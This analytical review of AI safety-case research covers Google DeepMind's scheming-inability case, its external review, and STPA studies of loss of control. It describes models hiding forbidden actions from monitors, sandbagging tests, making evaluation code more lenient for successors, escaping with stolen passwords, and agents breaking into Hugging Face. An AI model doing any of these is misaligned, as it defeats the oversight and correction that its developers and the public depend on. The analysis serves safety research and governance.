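Buhl and colleagues limited their paper to catastrophic risks because companies' safety frameworks focus on them, but they say that safety cases could address other risks too. The limit is reasonable for a paper but would weaken a real safety case, because minor failures can reveal a flaw that might later cause a major failure.

One suggestion from Feakins and colleagues is less convincing. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a conventional risk assessment might treat the severity as infinite, and they say that ALARP's gross-disproportion test eases this problem. But if the harm were infinite, any reduction in its probability would have infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate. The test is usable only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

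### Missing arguments and borrowed terms

A safety case needs arguments to show why its evidence supports its claims. Feakins and colleagues say that the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues gives only evidence, with no argument, for its claim about novel attacks. The claim is too broad for evidence alone to support. Company records could show that staff monitor for new threats, but someone would still have to argue that staff would notice an attack in time to stop it. Goemans and colleagues raise this doubt themselves.

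Three further charges concern the use of terms and ideas from assurance literature. The first is that Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into "hard standards", which would remove the flexibility that safety cases are supposed to provide. The charge omits that they recommend this only "where appropriate", to make reviews more objective and companies more accountable. Feakins and colleagues agree that safety cases need some standards around them. They want industry standards for AI similar to the safety integrity levels that engineers use to decide how much risk reduction a system needs.

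The second charge is about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues propose having a risk case alongside the safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave intended risk cases to replace safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected his idea. The historical correction is sound, but it does not show that having a risk case is a bad idea. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who included an assurance specialist, wrote three "counter-cases" that are much like risk cases.

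The third criticism is that a 2025 paper from Apollo Research proposes a "national security safety case", although engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate. Habli and colleagues call for closer integration of the two because frontier AI creates new security risks. Since some assurance specialists want to change the tradition themselves, AI researchers are hardly wrong merely for departing from it.

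### An example safety argument from York

Feakins and colleagues built their own example around two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing while pursuing different ones. The other is a model's ability to help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The argument has this outline:

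- The frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe.
  - The developer controls the risk from deceptive alignment.
    - Controls during development, with evidence
    - Controls at deployment, with evidence
    - Controls after deployment, with evidence
  - The developer controls the risk from CBRN capabilities.
    - Controls during development, with evidence
    - Controls at deployment, with evidence
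    - Controls after deployment, with evidence

The evidence comes from published research, including studies of training-data filtering, software that blocks harmful requests, and training methods that make models less likely to secretly pursue unintended aims (scheming).

In a separate hypothetical example about CBRN weapons, a model has dangerous knowledge because its training data contains relevant information and is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The developer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects,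 such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

This example improves on a bare inability argument because a reader can see what the developer did at each stage. It is still a template that no developer has filled in with results for any model. Like the work it criticises, it limits its main claim to catastrophes and starts with two chosen hazards instead of showing how a developer would search for all of them.

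Feakins and colleagues leave open who should accept the safety case, and they leave the rules and institutions that support safety cases to future research. They say that the "risk owner", or duty holder, decides whether to tolerate the remaining risk. British offshore law would not leave that decision to the operator alone. They also cite the 1992 offshore regulations as an example, as if these were still in force.

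### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness means knowledge of what the model is and how people are using it, together with the ability to exploit that knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

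1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

With *H* for severe harm, *S* for stealth and *A* for situational awareness, this is:

H → (S ∧ A); ¬S ∨ ¬A; therefore ¬H

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. To support the first premise, Google DeepMind's researchers compared AI with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, and would do the same for AI. They supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

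*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders examined this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had expertise in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

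The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a member of the review project, had developed with John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers examine every step of the argument and list its defeaters, the reasons it might fail. They check whether any general theory behind the argument applies to the system and whether the evidence supports the claims. If a doubt remains, someone must estimate the resulting risk and justify accepting it.

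### What was missing from the case?

Barrett and colleagues could not establish several basic facts about the system and its intended use:

- **Severe harm.** The safety case does not define it. In another paper, Google DeepMind's researchers said that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
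- **The system.** It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **The setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services with billions of users.
- **The hazards.** The company described three ways in which a model might sabotage its work, but published no hazard log, formal risk assessment or targets for reducing risk.
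- **The duration.** The company expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, without saying what measured change would end its validity.

The company had not provided a model of the system, so the reviewers made one with 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that gives the language model access to tools, and the language model's memory and monitors. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

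This gap matters because the other components can make the model more dangerous. A model with little awareness of its situation might learn more about that situation from instructions, stored memories or documents that employees provide. Software that links many harmless-looking steps could also help a model with limited stealth do something that no single step would reveal. The company may therefore have set the required level of ability too high.

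The reviewers also described possible routes to harm that the safety case had missed. In one, a model helps write the software that tests later models and makes the scoring slightly more lenient. A more dangerous successor then passes the weakened test. In another, a researcher running an experiment accidentally gives a model unrestricted internet access and an account with extensive permissions. The model steals passwords and continues to operate outside the company. The reviewers thought stealth and situational awareness would help the model do this but weren't essential. Five months after the review, an OpenAI model in training did reach the internet through a configuration error.

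### Does severe harm require expert stealth?

Barrett and colleagues offered two main counterexamples to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, an organisation's normal controls let through one bad change to important software, and no skilled saboteur was involved.

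The CrowdStrike incident is the stronger example, because the Knight Capital incident does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was less than half their $1 billion threshold, and they mention no deaths or casualties.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's argument is mainly about a model that tries to cause harm. They disprove the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but they show less about how much stealth a scheming model would need. Most software changes do no great damage, so a model would have to find a severely harmful one and get it past reviewers. Still, the CrowdStrike update shows that such a change can look ordinary enough to pass, which makes it doubtful that only the most skilled deceiver could succeed.

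Google DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples in the paper, only a short comparison between AI systems and employees. The company's researchers acknowledged that this comparison has some weaknesses, because an AI system may work much faster than a person, have more opportunities to cause harm, and produce more code than people can properly check.

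The label "inability argument" is also questionable because the argument depends on human oversight. Claiming that employees would catch a model that lacks expert stealth means relying on safeguards, which makes this partly a control argument in Clymer and colleagues' scheme. It therefore needs evidence that the employees and safeguards would catch such a model, just as an offshore operator must show that its fire protection works.

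### How much did the tests prove?

Barrett and colleagues found that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks themselves and weakly supported broader claims about real use. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests had the same basic design, in which the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine for one reason, such as poor use of software tools, so the nine results were not independent evidence.

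Two of the five stealth tests were more informative. In one, the model had to carry out a forbidden action and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. A test of whether models could influence human decisions measured persuasion more than stealth. Models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which hardly supports confidence in human oversight.

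The reviewers judged the strength of the evidence by asking how much more likely the results were if the company's claim was true than if it was false:

P(model fails the tests | it lacks the ability) ÷ P(model fails the tests | it has the ability)

They did not calculate this ratio because the probabilities would have been too subjective. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time and a model with it fails 5% of the time. The ratio is 19, and someone who was 50% confident that a model lacks the ability should become 95% confident after it fails. If models with the ability sometimes fail on purpose (known as sandbagging), so that they fail half the time, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the confidence to about 66%. Google DeepMind's researchers listed sandbagging as a limitation but did not rule it out.

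Better tests could raise the ratio, but Barrett and colleagues also see a limit to what any behavioural test can prove. They cite two 2025 papers by Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Where failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion (10⁻⁹). No known method can demonstrate this from a system's external behaviour alone, even for conventional software. Engineers therefore combine tests with evidence about the design, the development process and the organisation. This supports the York criticism of safety cases that concentrate on testing the finished model.

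The reviewers advised structuring the argument to show that the model lacked both stealth and situational awareness, although the company's logic requires it to lack only one. The extra requirement would protect against an error in the first premise. For example, a model without stealth might persuade employees to reduce their oversight, and a model without situational awareness might get the information it needed from its instructions.

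### Was the review fair?

The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for publishing the safety case and releasing its tests for others to use. They found the tests thoughtful and the main claim clear, and noted that an inability argument avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. The safety case was also more open about its structure and some of its weaknesses than most public explanations for releasing AI models.

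The specialists judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one. The company cited the case in the information it released with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If Phuong and colleagues meant the case only as research, they had less reason to publish a hazard log or a formal acceptance of the remaining risk. The undefined harm, the doubtful premise about stealth and the narrow tests would be weaknesses whether the case was meant for research or for a deployment decision.

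Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find these problems, but the evidence is mixed. Team members had already noticed many of the problems when they first read the case individually, and more experienced members found more. The team had studied the method the week before, and no other team reviewed the case without it, so the method's effect is hard to separate from that of expertise.

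The review shows that outsiders can find important problems with modest effort. Six people each worked one day a week for 13 weeks, or 78 working days in total. Working full time, the same team could in principle finish in 13 working days, less than the 20 business days of access that the EU Code recommends for independent evaluators. However, the review included only one round of comments and no direct tests of the model. Barrett and colleagues would have liked the company to answer their objections and provide missing documents. They say that with closer contact they could have returned the case early as incomplete.

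### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues had proposed a fuller structure for AI safety cases in 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside values such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects technical claims with their social and ethical consequences, and a grounded one uses established safety methods. The structure links four arguments:

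| Argument | What the developer or user must justify |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The system distributes benefits and risks fairly, and the people affected or their representatives can accept the trade-offs |
| System safety | The whole system, including its human operators and monitors, is safe enough in its setting |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one task meets the safety requirements of the system around it |
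| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes |

An experiment with medical AI shows how a hazard can lead to a change in training. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended large changes in 35% of the cases examined, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty to the quantity that the model learned to minimise:

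λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The penalty is zero for dose changes of up to 0.75 and grows for larger ones, and λ controls how strict it is. The researchers also changed some of the information the model received. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. This result came from existing patient records rather than new treatment. But a reader can follow the reasoning from the danger to the patient, through the limit on dose changes, to the training method and the result.

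Frontier AI is harder to treat in this way because its developers often do not know how people will use it. Habli and colleagues argue that a capability becomes dangerous only in a particular setting. Biological information from a model, for instance, contributes to an attack only if someone has the intention and resources to use it. They would therefore connect tests of the model to an analysis of the system and society in which it is used. But they say developers should prevent behaviour such as deceiving testers or undermining oversight, whatever the model's intended use.

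For the general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues redraw the argument of Clymer and colleagues in Goal Structuring Notation. In this argument, the developer considers each dangerous capability and argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues add a requirement to define terms such as "unacceptable outcome", which would have exposed one of the main gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case. They call existing work on the dangers of frontier models "significant and essential", a more favourable assessment than Habli and his co-authors gave the following year.

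This part of the BIG argument is also the least developed. The detailed examples concern specialised systems, such as the sepsis model and a satellite that detects wildfires. The example for general-purpose models is a joint British and American government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that users could get round some of its safeguards. Habli and colleagues say research on safety arguments for frontier models is at an early stage and call for case studies on real systems.

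They suggest that designing for safety may be more practical where companies use a frontier model for a particular purpose. A hospital or carmaker would then resemble an offshore operator, with a known system in a known setting, and the AI developer would be closer to an equipment supplier. The developer would still need a convincing safety case of its own, because this arrangement would not cover people who use a public chatbot for purposes no company has planned.

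## Why do system-safety researchers say the wrong lessons were borrowed?

Habli and colleagues tied safety partly to the setting in which people use a model. System-safety researchers, whose school of engineering is associated with Nancy Leveson, go further. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the technology, its users, the organisation that runs it and the regulations that govern it. In their view, tests of a model cannot establish that it is safe, because the same model may be harmless in one organisation and dangerous in another.

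In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applied this criticism to the International AI Safety Report. He welcomed its brief support for system-safety methods, but noted that the 96-author report left them out of its executive summary and concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk.

### Three of Leveson's lessons

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) earlier drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*. Three of them matter most for regulation.

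One lesson from system safety is that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. Suppose developers remove a measurable bias from software that predicts crime. Police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily may still make more arrests there, and developers may later retrain the software on records of those arrests. A regulator that approved the software after a fairness test would miss this harm, because the harm comes from how the police use the predictions.

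Leveson also teaches that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Dobbe recommends asking whether someone can control the system, which requires four things:

- a goal that includes limits the system must not cross
- the power to change what the system does
- feedback about what it is doing
- an accurate understanding of how it behaves

His example of failure is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt or had to sell their homes. The system relied on illegitimate data, lacked adequate safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. An estimate of its error rate would not have revealed these problems.

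This lesson is an argument against the numerical risk limits that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, and against part of British practice, since HSE uses such limits for industrial sites. Copying British law faithfully would therefore not fully satisfy system-safety researchers. But numbers let a regulator compare how strictly a company treats different dangers, which an analysis of control does not.

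The remaining lesson is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. Jens Rasmussen, a researcher on industrial safety, found that defences wear away when companies are under pressure to cut costs. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift. Major-hazard regimes offer good precedents. HSE, for instance, inspected offshore platforms and found poor maintenance on installations whose safety cases it had already accepted. The closest equivalent in the AI laws is the annual audits in Illinois.

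Developers could reply that the organisation around a model matters much less if the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. This inability argument applies only to models without dangerous abilities.

### What did organisations know before their disasters?

Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters, claiming in their abstract that the dangers behind Bhopal, Chernobyl and similar disasters were well known beforehand but that social, political and economic pressures prevented action. They do not return to Bhopal in the article, so none of their detailed cases comes from the chemical industry. The cases that best support their claim come from spaceflight, aviation, banking and social media.

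| Case | What people in the organisation knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Engineers warned that launching in cold weather raised the risk of failure | NASA launched the shuttle |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A new subsystem differed from the version on a military tanker | Boeing cited the tanker's record to regulators and did not tell pilots about the differences |
| Silicon Valley Bank | An internal stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened its bonds | The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later |
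| Instagram | Researchers at its owner, Meta, found effects on teenage girls' mental health | The company ignored the findings, according to former employee Frances Haugen |

The claim fits some of their other cases less well. At Chernobyl, the operators on the late shift did not recognise that a delayed test had put the reactor in a hazardous state. In another case, developers used past spending as a measure of illness in software meant to identify patients who needed extra care. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not notice this source of it.

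Confidential reporting and protection for critics help when employees know about a problem but their warnings are ignored. To find hazards that nobody has noticed, a company needs people to search for them systematically. Offshore law requires both, whereas the EU Code and California's SB 53 cover reporting and risk assessment more fully than they cover giving workers a formal part in the search.

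### Documents that do not change decisions

Kroll and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for adopting the appearance of safety without changing how an organisation works. They compare it with the way some employers produced only the minimum paperwork needed to satisfy rules on sexual harassment.

They apply the idea to documents that describe an AI model or its training data. Such documents can help if staff use them to make design choices, review tests and investigate failures. But a company can also write them afterwards to meet a requirement. A lot of irrelevant or incorrect documentation may be worse than none because it hides the information that matters.

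This is a warning about what could happen rather than a finding about how AI companies behave. Kroll and colleagues say there has been little research on whether AI documentation improves safety, and they want studies of how organisations use it. The warning is still relevant to the frameworks that SB 53 requires, because a company could publish a careful framework that its engineers rarely consult.

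Safety cases can also become symbolic compliance. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made, and offshore consultants have complained of documents that most workers never read. Copying the offshore document more faithfully would not prevent this problem, but inspectors can detect it by comparing the document with what staff do.

### Must a hazard have caused harm already?

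Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of existential risk from hypothetical future AI. They say it distracts from how risks arise in specific, existing systems, and they want AI safety to focus on present harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. They also criticise the people most concerned about existential risk for settling on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignoring safety science.

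The absence of a past catastrophe is no reason to exclude a risk, because a regime can address a hazard before it has hurt anyone. COMAH applies to a chlorine store even if the site has never had a leak, and an offshore operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, whether or not it has caused one before. Kroll and colleagues themselves define hazards as conditions that can lead to harm that has not yet happened.

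Their objection is stronger for systems that nobody has built, because an inspector cannot examine an imagined superintelligence as they would a chlorine tank, its valves and the houses nearby. But regulators can examine the AI agents that companies already run, which can write code and use the internet. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an investigator could ask which controls failed without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

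### Borrowed words and missing thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but weakening their meanings. They think this could lead officials to approve systems that only appear to meet established standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, and they are mainly concerned with military uses of AI.

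Their standard of comparison is the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which risks to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, the same as HSE's upper limit for members of the public, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote converts the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.)

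They give three main examples of changed meanings:

- **Safety case.** Google DeepMind's framework refers to a "robustness target" based on a safety case. In traditional practice, a risk analysis sets the target first and the safety case shows that the system meets it.
- **Affirmative case.** Anthropic used this term for an argument that its models would not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It gave no numerical limits, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that words such as "undermine" and "catastrophe" were too vague to test.
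- **Red teaming.** In cybersecurity, this is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. AI developers use the term for searching a model for harmful outputs.

The example about Google DeepMind is only partly convincing. The company could have meant that writing the safety case would show how strong its safeguards needed to be, and engineers also derive detailed requirements from hazard analysis. The company's framework also uses safety cases in the usual way, as a condition for releasing some models.

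The criticism of Anthropic's wording is fair, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found a similar problem with the term "severe harm". But Anthropic has since adopted a policy based on risk reports. The red-teaming example shows a real difference in meaning, though a different kind of test is not necessarily weaker.

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate a precise threshold with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for how dependable a protective system must be.

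| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a dangerous event would happen once a year without protection, and society will tolerate it once in 5,000 years. The protection must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. The required level therefore depends on an earlier decision about how much risk is tolerable.

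The two company examples show that developers had not made that decision in measurable terms. Because the developers set no number, the examples do not show that they chose a weaker one than engineers in other fields. AI researchers have suggested some strict numbers, such as the illustrative limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing on who should set the limits. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to help set them. The EU Code leaves the choice to companies, but not all AI researchers want that. Koessler and colleagues also favour having regulators set the limits.

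### How does STPA work?

System-safety researchers have an alternative to testing models in isolation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then examine each command and ask what would happen if the controller gave it wrongly, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, let it continue too long, or stopped it too soon. Finally, they trace the possible causes and write requirements to prevent them.

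Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to an AI agent that manages a calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. Each tool has worked as intended, yet the combination has caused harm. The analysis has five steps:

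1. Identify the people affected: the user and the others invited to the meeting.
2. Turn what they value into losses. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The others value prompt notice, so a late message is a loss.
3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Write requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change.
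5. Turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. For example, it would block an email containing information that is private from the recipient.

Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, an automated search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. When the rules were added, the search found no leaks among the sequences it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is preliminary because they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. The protection would also depend on private information being labeled correctly.

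They also limited their method to agents with a specific job, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. This supports the system-safety argument that engineers can't judge a system's safety without knowing how people will use it.

### What did STPA find at AI companies?

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a larger system, an imaginary frontier AI company that uses an agent to write its own software. They based the company on public documents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used "loss of control" to mean that people could no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe because there are no past cases from which to calculate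 it.

They used STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in a written plan for running a system and the other for studying how ordinary variations in people's work can gradually weaken controls.

The search for gaps produced about 50 findings. Public documents described access controls, monitoring and code review in some detail but said much less about who was responsible for them. Four tasks had no named person or team in charge:

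- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The second of these includes duties under SB 53. The documents also named someone who could expand the use of a model, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. A regulator could find out by asking for names, which is much easier than judging a long argument about a model's abilities.

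The STPA part of the study showed how a control could fail even though every component works. The safety team might correctly decide to shut down an agent but do so only after it had caused harm, because the warning arrived late or the approval procedure was slow. The time needed to stop an agent is:

detection time + decision time + shutdown time

The study mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. OpenAI later built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds. At a company with a 30-minute monitoring delay, an agent would still run for more than half an hour before such a control stopped it. A regulator that tested only the shutdown control would miss most of that time.

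The third method suggested that safeguards could weaken together. Managers might allow more exceptions to the access rules, remove alarms that seldom find anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while agents produce more code. Each decision could look sensible on its own. Reviewers might also read the agent's explanation first and become too willing to accept its code.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider requiring regular data on how well controls work, such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. The public would see totals or edited figures, while an auditor would receive the full data in confidence. Seveso similarly lets an operator protect sensitive information by publishing an edited safety report.

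The findings are only possible problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal records, did not rank the hazards, and acknowledge that other analysts might have found different ones. They also used a language model to suggest many of the accident scenarios. They did not compare STPA with a conventional audit, which might also have shown that the names were missing. Leveson complained in 2011 that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other methods, and the same complaint therefore applies to STPA at AI companies.

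Koessler and Schuett's 2023 list of techniques included both STPA and bow-tie diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use bow-ties because these start from a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

### Would these critics abandon safety cases?

None of these critics calls for abandoning safety cases. They agree with Feakins and colleagues that developers should look for hazards throughout a system's life and examine the organisation as well as the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think a properly prepared safety case is a sound way to show that a system meets a threshold, and that engineers have answered the objection about confirmation bias by listing defeaters.

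Kroll and colleagues see some value in safety cases because these can give critics a formal role. But they cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or colleagues treated it as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. OpenAI's dissent report meets only some of these conditions, because its writer works for the company and has no veto under the published procedure.

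The critics disagree about ALARP. Khlaaf and Myers West accept it as part of the definition of safety. Kroll and colleagues warn that it can make a risk look acceptable because reducing it would be expensive, and they would rather eliminate hazards through design. That is better where possible, but the operator of an oil platform cannot eliminate the oil and still needs a way to decide how much protection is enough.

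The system-safety view conflicts most with a safety case for a general-purpose model that has no defined use. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess safety "in general", and compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. Dobbe titled the conclusion of his 2025 response "'Safe General-Purpose AI' is an oxymoron". If they are right, a developer could write a valid safety case for a hospital's diagnostic assistant but not for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything.

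Habli and colleagues disagree, since their BIG structure includes an argument for general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues take a middle position, accepting that some safety cases may have to cover only particular applications. A regulator that adopted the stricter view would have to approve uses of a model one at a time and could not approve its unrestricted release based on any set of tests.
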